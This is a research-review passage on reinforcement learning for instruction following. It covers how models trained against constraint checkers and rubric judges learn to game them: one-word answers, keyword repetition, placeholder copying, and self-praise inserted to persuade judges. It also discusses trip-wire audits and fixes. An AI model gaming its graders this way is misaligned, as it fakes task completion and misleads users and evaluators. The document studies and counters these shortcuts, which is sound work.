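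Heavier training also teaches models things that light tuning can't. On *ContractBench* (2026), a set of 33 tasks that require calling software tools, every base model scored 0% because base models haven't learned the format for calling a tool. Instruction-tuned versions of the same size did better, but the benchmark also showed that later updates aimed at helpfulness could reduce compliance.

The habits that Hewitt and colleagues' mathematics model learned mostly appeared on problems like those it had trained on, which is somewhat reassuring. By analogy, training on word limits might not affect how a model responds to prompts that contain only vague requirements. But users combine vague requirements with checkable ones. The stairlift prompt has a word limit, so it resembles the prompts in constraint training, and any habits the model learned there would probably affect the whole letter.

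## Experiments that reward only checkable constraints

Since 2025, several teams have tested whether constraint training leaves habits like these. They train a model with a constraint checker as its only reward, then compare its answers with those it gave before the training. If its constraint scores rise while its answers get worse, the training has weakened something the checker doesn't measure.

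### Training a finished chatbot on constraints alone

Pyatkin and colleagues started from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after preference training, when it could already answer ordinary requests. They then trained it on prompts that each contained several constraints. The model made 16 attempts at each prompt, and the only reward for each attempt was the sum of its checker scores across the constraints.

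They also built a new benchmark, IFBench, to test whether the skill carried over to constraints the model had never practiced. Most of its 300 prompts combine a request from real chat logs with one or two of 58 new kinds of constraint, and people checked that each constraint made sense with its request. Some constraints are fairly ordinary, such as a minimum and maximum word count. Others require the response to contain two statements for every question, or to begin each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

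The table shows four versions of the model. The released Tülu 3 had much less constraint training, and the last version was trained with a reward model as an additional grader.

| Test | Starting model | Released Tülu 3 | Constraints only | Constraints and reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (familiar constraints) | 81.1 | 82.4 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench (new constraints) | 25.5 | 28.9 | 44.6 | 30 |
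| AlpacaEval 2 (general requests) | 33.5 | 34.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.3 | 87.6 | 83.2 | – |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 68.7 | 68.2 | 66.4 | – |

In AlpacaEval 2, a judge model compares a model's answers to general requests with another model's answers, and the score is the percentage of wins, corrected for length. Constraint training lowered the model's score by more than a third. Pyatkin and colleagues described the harm to other tests as slight, which is fair for mathematics and knowledge but understates the drop on AlpacaEval. The AlpacaEval requests have no added constraints, so the damage spread beyond prompts like those in training.

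Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate answers to the IFEval and IFBench prompts, showing it each request with the constraints removed. It gave the starting model's answers higher ratings on both.

One of the trained model's answers shows how bad the results could get. The user asked which price cut would bring the most profit to a flower shop that sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and sells 25 more for every yuan it takes off the price. The answer also had to be at least 972 words long, use "interview" five times, include "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder", and highlight six sections. The model wrote those five words in bold, over and over. It could have met the constraints and still solved the problem, because a few lines of algebra give the answer, a cut of 19.60 yuan for a daily profit of 10,404 yuan. But the reward didn't depend on solving it.

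Training probably leads to nonsensical answers because sensible ones fail the checks more often. If no word may appear more than four times, each added sentence makes it more likely that "the" will appear a fifth time, while a one-word answer always passes. If the answer must be very long and contain certain keywords, repeating those keywords is one of the safest ways to pass.

The training generalized to some extent. The model improved by 19.1 points on kinds of constraint it had never seen, and in another run, removing all constraints about upper and lower case from training barely affected the IFEval score. This is roughly what Ngo would expect from training on varied instructions. But the improvement was in meeting constraints, and performance on general requests got worse. Generalization was uneven even among constraints: a model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits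 of 1 to 20 than a model trained on limits of 1 to 20.

### Dose, and a second grader

The released Tülu 3 came from the same starting model, and its AlpacaEval score did not fall. According to *Tulu 3*, half of the roughly 30,000 reinforcement learning prompts had constraints and half were mathematics problems. The developers used a fairly strong penalty for drifting from the starting model, saved a copy of the model every 40 to 100 steps, and kept the copy that did best on their development tests. When they weakened the penalty, average scores across all tests usually fell, and some answers to prompts with constraints became visibly over-optimized.

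This is good evidence that a little constraint training is harmless, but the training also had little effect. It raised the IFEval score by 1.3 points, compared with 11.1 in the constraints-only run. The 70-billion-parameter version gained 0.6 points on IFEval and 0.2 on AlpacaEval.

Pyatkin and colleagues tried to keep more of the gain by adding a reward model. If V is the checker's reward and S is the reward model's score, the final reward is

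- V + 1, if V is above zero and S is above 7
- V − 0.5, if V is above zero and S is 7 or below
- V, if V is zero or below

A score of 7 was about average for this reward model. An explanation of the stairlift contract that meets its word limit now gets a higher reward if it also reads like a good answer, while "Fee. Fee. Stairs." loses half a point. This change restored most of the AlpacaEval score, but it reduced the gain on IFBench from 19.1 points to 4.5. The reported scores come from 1,100 training steps, so a longer run might have gained more.

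The reward model scores the whole answer, so it reintroduces the problems of such graders, including their tendency to favor vague wording. It would probably give the flower-shop answer a low score, but it might well give a high score to a pleasant letter that omits the fee.

### The same collapse in another laboratory

In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment at AI21 Labs with a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the training constraints from Pyatkin and colleagues. The model's score on IFBench rose from 27.0% to 43.0%. On held-out prompts of the same kind as the training prompts, its median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps and 18 after 390. At step 390, 38% of its answers had fewer than 30 words and earned at least 0.8 out of 1.

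One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word repeated more than four times. The model's entire response was the word "China", which received full marks because the reward covered only the limit on repetition.

Goldstein and colleagues then trained the same model on their own data, in which most of the reward depends on content. A model judge checks, for example, whether a section on the ice hockey world championships covers the first official tournament. The median answer length stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and no high-scoring answer had fewer than 30. These prompts asked for structured documents, which might have kept the answers long, so Goldstein and colleagues also tried a version with plain prompts like the original ones. Answers didn't collapse in that version either, though its topics still differed from those of the original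 prompts.

Their judge was lenient, passing 45 of the 78 answers that people had failed. Including the few answers it wrongly failed, its J was about 0.40. Even so, having it grade content was apparently enough to prevent one-word answers.

The harm on outside tests was much smaller than the collapse in length suggests. After 180 steps of constraint-only training, the model lost 1.8 points on AdvancedIF, a benchmark with expert-written rubrics, and 0.8 points on ComplexBench, which also tests requirements that need judgment. The model may have given its shortest answers mostly to prompts that looked like the training data. In another comparison, *QUBRIC* (2026) found that a model trained on verifiable constraints reached 89.4 on IFEval but got worse on Arena-Hard, which tests answer quality on difficult prompts.

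### The term the checker leaves out

The earlier split by Bayes' rule comes from *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, in which Yoon, Seo and colleagues looked for a way to reward the part that a checker omits. In logarithms, the best answer y to a request x with constraints c maximizes

log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

The checker's reward stands in for only the first term and omits the second, which is high when the answer would be a natural reply to the request alone.

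Yoon and colleagues estimated the second term by giving the starting model only the request and averaging the log-probabilities it assigned to the tokens of each answer. For the smallest model they trained, the average was −1.50 before training, or a probability of about 22% for a typical token. After constraint-only training it was −5.91, or about 0.3%, so the starting model would hardly ever have written these answers when given only the request.

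That first experiment covered five settings: Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with and without "thinking" (reasoning in text before answering), and the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. Yoon and colleagues trained the models on about 95,000 prompts with one to five constraints each, then tested them on IFBench. GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10 how well each answer dealt with the request.

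Average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, but average response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell in all five settings, and it fell most with constraints on individual words. These constraints were the hardest for the models at the start, and the models also improved on them the most.

Some of this loss may come from obeying awkward constraints. If a model used to ignore the rule about alphabetical order and now follows it, its summary will probably be worse. On prompts where a failed check became a pass, quality fell by 2.05 points. But it also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model passed the check both before and after training. The starting model had already met those constraints with better answers, so the constraints themselves can't explain that loss. In one such case, the user wanted a piece of code explained without using any word more than five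 times. The starting model passed with a decent explanation, while the trained model answered only "config".

ComplexBench shows which requirements suffered. It scores several kinds separately, and three of them are in this table, before and after constraint-only training.

| Model | Meaning | Usefulness and accuracy | Format and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.6 → 47.4 | 51.1 → 40.9 | 50.7 → 50.5 |
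| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | 60.1 → 57.0 | 54.9 → 50.9 | 51.5 → 55.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.5 → 58.4 | 60.3 → 52.6 | 55.6 → 56.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 67.4 → 66.5 | 63.3 → 62.6 | 57.7 → 63.1 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 60.8 → 56.4 | 58.9 → 50.0 | 51.4 → 55.4 |

Scores mostly fell for vague requirements and rose for checkable ones. Scores for meaning and usefulness fell in all five settings, while scores for format rose in four. A fourth category, word usage, is a partial exception, because its scores fell in every setting even though a program can check many rules about words.

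### Putting the missing term back

Yoon and colleagues rewarded the missing term directly when training Qwen3-1.7B, adding a bonus that grows with the answer's likelihood. The model learned a different shortcut, repeating itself to raise the likelihood, since repeated text is very easy to predict. Answers grew to more than three times their original length, and their quality fell below that of the model trained on constraints alone.

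Their own method, CALIF, pays a fixed bonus for likelihood within a certain range. Before training, the starting model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without. Yoon and colleagues measure how likely each answer is given the request alone, and the two results usually become the bottom and top of the range. During training, a new answer then falls into one of three cases:

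- Below the range, it gets only the checker's reward.
- Inside the range, it gets the checker's reward plus 0.1, provided it met at least one constraint.
- Above the range, it gets nothing, whatever constraints it met.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the range for the stairlift prompt is −1.5 to −1.1. A sensible letter that scores −1.3 gets the bonus. "Fee. Fee. Stairs." scores −6, so it keeps its marks for the constraints but gets no bonus. A letter that repeats "There is no need to worry" thirty times might score −0.4, which earns nothing.

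Quality fell as far without the bottom of the range as it had with no repair, and by about half a point without the top. The table shows the main results for Qwen3-1.7B, including an attempt to fix the problem with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model (KL regularization).

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.22% | 3.98 | 485 |
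| Checker only | 41.44% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Checker plus direct likelihood reward | 36.78% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| Checker plus bonus inside the range | 28.78% | 4.01 | 550 |
| Checker with strong KL penalty | 23.00% | 3.98 | – |

The strong KL penalty returned quality to its starting level by preventing almost all of the learning, so constraint satisfaction rose by less than one point. CALIF raised constraint satisfaction by 6.56 points at the same quality. Across all five settings, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction to 34.64% and left quality at 4.59, keeping a little less than half of the gain from constraint-only training.

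CALIF's use for vague instructions is limited because its standard is the starting model's own answers. A fluent letter without the fee clause may be just as likely under that model as one that includes it. The range keeps a model from starting to write keyword lists, but it can't train the model to mention bad news if the model didn't already tend to.

### An intent check and trip wires

Another fix, used in *IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025), is to have a model judge identify the intent behind an instruction and check whether the answer fulfilled it. The paper gives the example of a user who wants a blog post title inside double angle brackets. A script that only looks for the brackets would accept the literal text "<<title>>". The model being trained gets a reward of 1 if the answer passes the intent check and every other check, and 0 otherwise.

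They also tested whether the model was still cheating, using trap prompts called "trip wires" that they kept out of training so that the model couldn't learn to avoid detection. These prompts invite four known shortcuts: copying placeholders, filling a list with dummy entries, repeating text to reach a length, and copying section markers with nothing under them. The hack rate is the share of trap prompts on which the model takes at least one of these shortcuts. This test is a small version of the audit that Ngo hoped developers would keep separate from training.

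The intent check lowered the hack rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. The rate peaked at 65.74% when Guo and colleagues trained with scripts alone. A KL penalty didn't solve the problem here either.

Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.64% on IFEval before training and 83.73% after training with the intent check. Without the check, it reached 90.0%, partly because it cheated more. A developer who chose between the two trained models by their IFEval scores would have picked the worse one, which is the selection effect that worried Christiano.

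With the intent check in place, a larger model with 32 billion parameters improved from 79.48% to 87.43% on IFEval. It also gained about four points on FollowBench, which includes open-ended constraints, and its average on general tests barely changed. But the trip wires only catch crude tricks, so they would miss a well-written explanation that leaves something out.

### How a constraint habit reaches other tasks

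The fall in AlpacaEval scores suggests that training on keywords and word counts can worsen answers to prompts that have neither. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, found one way this happens. They trained two base models to meet constraints and then gave them problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with up to 32 attempts at each.

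The longer the constraint training went on, the fewer problems the models could solve, whether they had 4 attempts or 32. They also increasingly began their responses by stating an answer instead of working through the problem first, as they had before.

Training changed the models' predictions almost entirely in the first few words of an answer. Wei and colleagues compared the trained and original models' predictions at each position in the same text. On AIME problems, the difference at the first token was about 70 times the typical later difference for one model and 107 times for the other. The trained models' preferred first token had typically ranked around fifteenth in the original models. When Wei and colleagues controlled how an answer opened, the opening affected how often a model could reach a correct solution. The models had mostly kept their ability to reason, but they no longer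 opened their answers in ways that led them to use it.

This fits Laubrock's finding that a small training signal can change how a model uses its knowledge without removing it. A model that opens the stairlift letter with a terse list may never get to the sentence about the fee, even though it can interpret the clause correctly.

Wei and colleagues ran each kind of training only once, so the exact figures could change with repeated runs. They also found that training on mathematics can cause narrowing. It raised the share of IFEval prompts on which one model met the constraints in a single attempt by 6.5 points, but lowered the share on which it could meet them within 32 attempts by 9.8 points. When they trained a model on mathematics and then on constraints, they faced the same trade-off with KL penalties as Yoon and colleagues. The strongest penalty largely preserved the model's mathematical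 ability but allowed the smallest gain on constraints.

### Evidence on the other side

Constraint-only training improved one of Yoon and colleagues' five models, Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, on six of the nine scores from the three rubric benchmarks, including all three from FollowBench. The model met every criterion on 41.13% of AdvancedIF prompts before training and 44.61% after, a difference larger than the variation between repeated tests.

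That result supports the decoupling argument, because experts wrote the AdvancedIF rubrics to cover whole instructions. The support may be weaker than it looks, since rubrics can contain plenty of checkable criteria. On ComplexBench, which scores format, meaning and usefulness separately, this model gained 5.35 points on format and lost a little under one point on each of the other two. Its answers on IFBench also got worse.

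Still, the losses on ComplexBench were clearly smaller for the thinking models, and smallest for the larger of the two. Reasoning before answering may help a model plan how to meet a constraint while still dealing with the request. If so, the problem could shrink as models improve. But Yoon and colleagues also trained the thinking models at a higher learning rate and allowed them longer responses, so the smaller losses may have other causes. They also found that among much larger released models, those that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse answers on IFBench.

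No constraint-only run reported in these studies used a model with more than 8 billion parameters. Guo and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model, but they kept the intent check throughout. The experiments also deliberately use the checker as the only reward, whereas developers such as NVIDIA combine it with other rewards.

Many of the constraints are also strange, which is another reason for caution. Few people ask for ten palindromes, or for a reply that uses only words whose length is a prime number. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints can seem contrived, because they had to choose ones a program could check. Some of their training constraints require the model to repeat the request and "not answer the actual request". Rewarding that could plausibly teach a model to neglect requests, and an ordinary limit of 150 words might do much less harm. The flower-shop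 prompt and the losses on prompts models already passed show that conflict between constraint and request isn't the whole explanation. But none of these experiments trained a model only on the kinds of limit people commonly set.

The quality ratings may exaggerate the damage too. Yoon and colleagues told the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity. Because depth counts, the judge could mark down a good one-sentence explanation for being short, even when the user asked for one sentence. This probably explains some of the 2.05-point fall on newly passed prompts. It can't explain all the damage, since scores also fell on AlpacaEval, which corrects for length, and on ComplexBench, which uses yes-or-no questions about particular requirements.

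### Crowding out, with less to go on for the rest

These experiments show crowding out, one of the three things that "weaker" could mean. The answers end up worse than they were before training, which undertraining alone can't explain. The result is well established for small models trained heavily on constraints alone, but much less so for milder training.

Rewarding only checkable constraints makes models worse mostly at carrying out the request itself. Few of the tests measure vague constraints such as "without alarming her" separately, and the ComplexBench scores for meaning and usefulness come closest to doing so.

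The experiments are a poor test of undertraining because the checker gave no reward for following vague requirements. *VerIF* includes a slightly more informative comparison. About 77.7% of the constraints in its training data were vague, and a model trained with code checks alone did much worse than one trained with both code checks and a judge for the vague constraints. Undertraining would produce such a gap, but crowding out could too.

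The output "<<title>>" shows some apparent compliance, since it passes the script's check for a title, though no reader would take it for one. But these graders had no way to judge the request itself, so the models didn't need to be convincing. A customer who received "Fee. Fee. Stairs." would complain the same day. A soothing letter that leaves out the fee is more likely to come from training against a grader that tries to judge the explanation and sometimes gets it wrong.

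## Experiments that also grade vague requirements

Several teams have added a grader that can judge tone and whether a response makes sense. If models got worse at following vague requirements only because training didn't reward it, models trained with this grader should improve on both vague and checkable requirements.

### Adding a judge to the checker

*VerIF* offers the cleanest comparison, because its team trained the same model with and without a judge. To build the prompts, they took 25,000 existing instructions with answers and had a model list constraints that each answer already met, such as its style. Because the constraints came from real answers, few combinations were impossible to satisfy. A script added length limits based on each answer's length. After filtering, about 22,000 instructions remained, with an average of 6.2 constraints each.

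During training, short programs check the length, format and keyword constraints and return 1 only if the answer meets all of them. QwQ-32B, a model that reasons in text before deciding, judges the other constraints together and likewise returns 1 only if the answer meets them all. The reward is the average of the two scores. If a prompt asks for a calm letter about a stairlift in at most 150 words, a letter that is short enough but frightens the reader earns 0.5, as does a calm letter of 200 words.

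The main starting point was Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning but before preference training. Unlike IFEval, CFBench covers a wide range of constraint types.

| Reward | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.4 | 63.0 |
| Programs, checkable constraints only | 74.7 | 59.0 |
| Judge, vague constraints only | 76.2 | 73.0 |
| Judge, all constraints | 81.7 | 70.0 |
| Programs and judge | 84.5 | 72.0 |

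When only programs supplied the reward, the CFBench score fell below its starting level. That looks like crowding out, but CFBench mixes both kinds of constraint, so we can't tell which kind suffered. More surprisingly, the third row shows that a model rewarded only for vague constraints improved more on IFEval than one rewarded only for checkable ones. However, about three quarters of the constraints were vague, and the programs' all-or-nothing reward was hard to earn, so the model may have had less to learn from the programs.

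General answers didn't get much worse either. The model's AlpacaEval score rose from 7.9 to 22.0, whereas Pyatkin and colleagues' constraint-only training cut their model's score by a third. But their model had already been through preference training and started at 33.5, so its score had more room to fall. *VerIF*'s other starting model, a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek R1, fell from 16.6 to 15.5 on AlpacaEval while gaining 15.7 points on IFEval. The judge seems to prevent the worst damage. It's unclear how much the judge improved tone or style, because *VerIF* breaks down its results by type only on IFEval.

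### Writing the checklist

*VerIF*'s judge gives a single verdict on all the vague constraints. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) splits each instruction into yes-or-no questions and grades the response on each one. The team compared two ways of writing the questions. The direct method asks a model to list what the instruction requires. The other has several small models attempt the task, then asks a larger model to list all the ways their attempts could fail and give each a weight from 0 to 100.

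They wanted objective questions, because wrongly passing a bad answer often harms reinforcement learning more than wrongly failing a good one. They also wanted each question to test only one thing, so that it would be easier to check. They rated 50 checklists themselves and found that listing failures produced better questions on both counts and covered more of what mattered. GPT-4o's ratings of 500 checklists showed the opposite for coverage, with 64.8 for the failure-based lists and 69.2 for the direct ones, so questions that are easier to grade may leave out more of the instruction.

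An invented example shows how. Suppose the residents of a building are voting on a stairlift for the shared staircase, and one of them asks for a leaflet in favor, adding "make it persuasive but fair". The direct method might give "Is it persuasive?" and "Is it fair?", which lose nothing but leave the judge where it started. Now suppose the small models' drafts include one that ignores the cost, one that never takes a side, and one that calls opponents heartless. Their failures suggest a more useful list:

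1. Does the leaflet ask residents to vote for the stairlift?
2. Does it give at least two reasons?
3. Does it state the cost to each household?
4. Does it mention an objection and reply to it?
5. Does it avoid insulting people who disagree?

The list catches all three bad drafts, and it makes the judge look for the cost, which a hurried rater might forget. But "Some neighbors dislike the color, but safety comes first" passes the fourth question, even if the neighbors' real objection is that the rail would block the fire escape. No question covers whether opponents would recognize their own case, or whether the leaflet would persuade anyone. The list also loses the balance the user wanted, a leaflet that argues as hard as it can without misleading anyone, because it marks each part separately. A sixth question, "Would an opponent accept this account of their objection?", would recover some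 of what is lost, but it would be neither objective nor easy to check.

*Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) likewise argues that in creative writing, adding up scores for the parts can't reconstruct a judgment that a work is right as a whole. Some tools also deliberately avoid such requirements. The filtering rules in *Rubricon* (2026), a system for writing and refining rubrics, target "vague stylistic requirements" unless the prompt made them concrete.

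Models also miss requirements that people would think of. In *RubricBench* (2026), a user asks for Java code that converts SQL database queries into another database's format and handles "all the cases", which is impossible. An answer that only looks complete fails the human-written rubric, which covers feasibility and honesty, but passes the model-written one, which is an implementation checklist. The best rubric-writing method that *RubricBench* tested recovered 53.8% of the human criteria.

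### What checklist training improved

Viswanathan and colleagues wrote checklists of questions for 130,000 instructions from real chat logs. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote two answers to each instruction. A larger model scored each answer on each question 25 times, and the team averaged the scores. Where a program could check a question exactly, they averaged in the program's result. They kept the 40% of answer pairs whose scores differed most on at least one question, and trained Qwen to prefer the answer with the higher weighted score.

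FollowBench splits the results by type of constraint. The figures are the percentage of prompts on which the model met every constraint.

| Graders | Format | Style | Situation | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 60.0 | 87.3 | 78.1 | 60.0 |
| Programs only | 62.7 | 90.7 | 81.8 | 59.2 |
| Judge only | 68.7 | 91.3 | 80.0 | 55.2 |
| Programs and judge | 64.0 | 90.7 | 80.0 | 66.4 |

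With both graders, all four types improved, and content improved most. Content constraints are mostly vague because they narrow an open question, for example by asking that a forecast of interest rates also consider inflation. The gain on content is the best evidence so far that rewarding vague requirements works. Some of the other figures are odd enough to suggest a lot of noise. The judge alone did best on format, and programs alone improved style as much as both graders together.

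When the team collected fewer than 25 scores per question to save money, IFEval results held steady, but performance on content and situation constraints dropped noticeably. Random grading errors seem to have hurt performance on vague requirements most, which is how those requirements would end up undertrained.

The programs didn't always help. In an experiment that started from a base model, the style-corrected Arena-Hard score fell from 24.1 to 21.6 when the programs and the judge graded together, and rose to 27.1 when the judge graded alone.

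### Expert rubrics and a trained judge

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), from Meta's instruction-following team, describes a pipeline that uses a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, in three roles. The team paid experts to write rubrics, then trained one copy of the model on several thousand of their examples to write rubrics itself. The F1 score for overlap between its rubrics and held-out expert rubrics rose from 0.639 to 0.790.

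Another copy was trained as the judge, using examples in which experts had assessed model answers criterion by criterion and recorded a verdict and a reason for each. It was first trained to imitate about 5,000 of these examples, then trained on about 14,000 more with a reward for matching the experts' verdicts. Its F1 score against human verdicts rose from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini.

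The third copy, the model they wanted to improve, earned a reward of 1 if the judge passed every criterion and 0 otherwise. On the AdvancedIF benchmark, it met every criterion on 66.4% of complex single prompts, up from 60.7%. The rate rose from 51.0% to 56.4% on instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, and from 42.4% to 51.5% on developers' standing instructions. The IFEval score barely changed, from 89.9 to 90.0, so the model had little room left to improve on the simplest constraints.

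These categories record where an instruction came from, and each mixes tone with length and format, so they don't show how much of the gain was in vague requirements. The benchmark also excludes the vaguest requirements, because He and colleagues avoided prompts with ambiguous intentions.

They also tried giving partial credit for each criterion met. The average score was 53.6%, against 58.1% with the all-or-nothing reward, and on complex single prompts the model did worse than before training (49.8%). Partial credit did better than the all-or-nothing reward on carried-over instructions, but it lets a model make up for failing a hard criterion by passing easy ones.

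### How models game a rubric

In early experiments, Viswanathan and colleagues' models sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the response instead of the response itself. An overview of the leaflet could mention the cost, an objection and two reasons without persuading anybody. To prevent such overviews, the team added a requirement to every checklist, at full weight, that the response directly address the request, stay on topic and suit the context. This requirement is vague and tests several things at once, although the team had tried to keep the checklist questions objective and limited to one thing each.

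He and colleagues' model learned to add self-praise, such as "all instructions are followed", to its answers to persuade the judge. When asked for number jokes for a kindergarten class, one version explained in brackets after each joke which requirements it met. He and colleagues added two criteria to every rubric, one against such additions and one against answers that break off mid-sentence, and report that this solved the problem in their experiments.

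Training the judge also helped, but not with everything. When asked for a dragon-themed birthday party invitation that used only five exclamation points, the model trained against the untrained judge kept rewriting the invitation and counting the exclamation points in its response. The model trained against the better judge wrote one clean invitation, but used ten exclamation points instead of five.

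A model can also break instructions by adding praise for how well it followed them. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) counted how often models trained with several different rubric graders ended their answers with a summary or self-assessment. One did so in 133 of its 541 IFEval answers, up from 10 before training, and failed 63% of the constraints on capital letters. Its accuracy was 12 points higher on IFEval's looser check, so text added around the answer caused many of its failures. The other models rarely added such endings.

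These tricks are easy to spot, but cases in medicine and science are harder because few answers there can be checked against a key. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguished two ways a model can get undeserved marks. It can fool the judge, or it can satisfy a rubric that leaves something out. To measure the first, they took the criteria the model had newly learned to pass and calculated the share of those passes that three stronger models all rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share in medicine rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The judges' most common mistake was to pass a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them.

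Training with a stronger judge didn't fix the rubric's flaws. When the three models graded the medical answers with the rubric, they preferred the trained model's on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points after training, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a reason, though they didn't test it by changing the rubrics. Over 90% of the rubric weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and it is much easier to list the facts an answer should mention than every way it could mislead. The stairlift letter is an exception because its fault is an omission, which one rubric line would catch. But a rubric full of such lines could lead to a letter so long that the grandmother stops reading before she gets to the fee.

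Proposed defenses mostly address the judge or the particular rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random part of the rubric at each step. *Rubric Dropout* measures gaming by comparing the training judge's scores with a stronger judge's. Because both judges apply the same criteria, the comparison can show that the training judge was fooled, but not that the rubric omits a requirement.

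### The trouble with adding up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that part of the problem lies in how developers combine the criteria. The team trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with the usual weighted sum, then tested it on HealthBench, a set of health conversations. The model's score on criteria written for each conversation (coverage) rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on criteria that physicians had agreed on (appropriateness), which the team kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the advice to see a doctor.

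In a weighted sum, the extra reward for meeting criterion i more often is fixed at

wᵢ / W

where wᵢ is its weight and W is the total. A reminder to drink water can pay as much as the right decision about an emergency, and it is far easier to produce. Before any training, the team edited the untrained model's answers to see what the reward favored. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points, and deleting the most important advice cost 0.9.

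They then grouped the criteria so that a group earns its weight only if the answer meets all of them. If the model meets each criterion independently with probability p, the extra reward for criterion i becomes

(weight of the group / W) × (product of p for the group's other criteria)

In the leaflet example, each of the five equally weighted questions adds 0.2 to the reward when scored separately. If they are scored as one group, the model earns the reward only by meeting all five. Meeting one question then adds 0.06 on average if the model meets each of the other four half the time, and 0.66 if it meets each of them 90% of the time. Grouping therefore removes the reward for meeting only the easy questions and increases the reward for meeting the last remaining one.

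Grouping the criteria without rewording them raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9. Having the judge read the whole list and give one score raised it to 36.7. Making the answers 42% shorter had almost no effect. So summing the scores for individual criteria missed some of how the criteria fit together. The team's full method, which also rewrote the groups and added conditions for failing them, reached 36.8, still well below the untrained model.

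### Do rubrics grade vague instructions or replace them?

An optimist can read these experiments as showing that rubrics extend grading to vague instructions. On this view, a judge with a decent rubric can reward content and style, models improve on both, and better rubrics and judges should close the remaining gap. The opposing view is that a rubric replaces a vague instruction with several checkable ones, so any quality the rubric leaves out still goes unrewarded, as it did when a program only counted words.

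Both views predict higher rubric scores, so those scores can't show which view is right. A better test would randomly split the requirements of each vague instruction, put half in the training rubric and keep the rest hidden. People who had never seen the rubric would grade answers from before and after training, both on the hidden requirements and as a whole. If scores on the hidden requirements rose nearly as much as scores on the listed ones, the model would have learned something about the instruction itself, but if they stayed flat or fell, it would have learned only to meet the listed requirements.

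The physicians' criteria come closest to such a test, and in medicine the result favors the skeptics. But the judges were models, and the untrained model had scored well partly by giving cautious answers that left most requirements unmet. In other fields, *Scoring Higher* found that appropriateness fell by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue but rose by 16.0 in writing, where judges with no rubric also strongly preferred the trained model. The team couldn't explain the difference, but they suggest that the model may work new material into a piece of writing instead of tacking it on. The leaflet is also a piece of writing, so it may fare better than the medical results suggest.

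Rubrics seem to work less well in law. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports a benchmark of legal tasks on which rubric scores had a correlation of only 0.150 with the true ranking of answers, compared with 0.908 when answers were compared in pairs. The benchmark tested grading, and nobody trained a model on those scores, but scores that rank answers so poorly would be poor feedback for training.

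Other evidence of carry-over is weaker than it looks. In *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), models trained with rubrics for general chat improved on criteria that physicians had written for the harder HealthBench conversations. This improvement may not reflect learning beyond the training rubrics, because the HealthBench score resembles the coverage score, which rose in the other study while appropriateness fell sharply. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a small model on 80% of AdvancedIF's 402 complex single prompts. Style, phrasing and format improved most, while some criteria about content and facts stayed unmet. Gains on IFEval were too small to rule out chance.

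*Scoring Higher* also trained the model by imitation, on example responses released with the same rubrics. Appropriateness rose from the untrained model's 54.1 to 66.3, and coverage rose as well. Good examples have qualities that nobody listed, and a model can learn some of them by copying the examples, without a grader.

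## Observations of released models

Tests of released models can show whether the weaknesses of small experimental models persist in finished products. They are much less useful for identifying which part of the training is responsible, because companies don't release models trained on constraints alone or on rubrics alone.

### Constraint scores and answer quality

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* tested leading models on IFBench, a benchmark of unfamiliar constraints. IFBench's programs scored how well each model satisfied the constraints. To measure response quality, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rate from 1 to 10 how well an answer dealt with the request, then averaged the three ratings. Models that satisfied more constraints tended to get lower average ratings for quality.

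These models might have been worse at answering requests in general, so Yoon and colleagues also gave models the requests without the constraints. All the models in this comparison scored highly. Adding the constraints lowered the quality of every model's responses, and the largest drops were among the models that satisfied the constraints most often.

In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered a request with a proper explanation, which received an average rating of 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model's whole answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". This answer passed the check but received a quality rating of 2.00. An explanation containing exactly five numbers would also have met the requirement.

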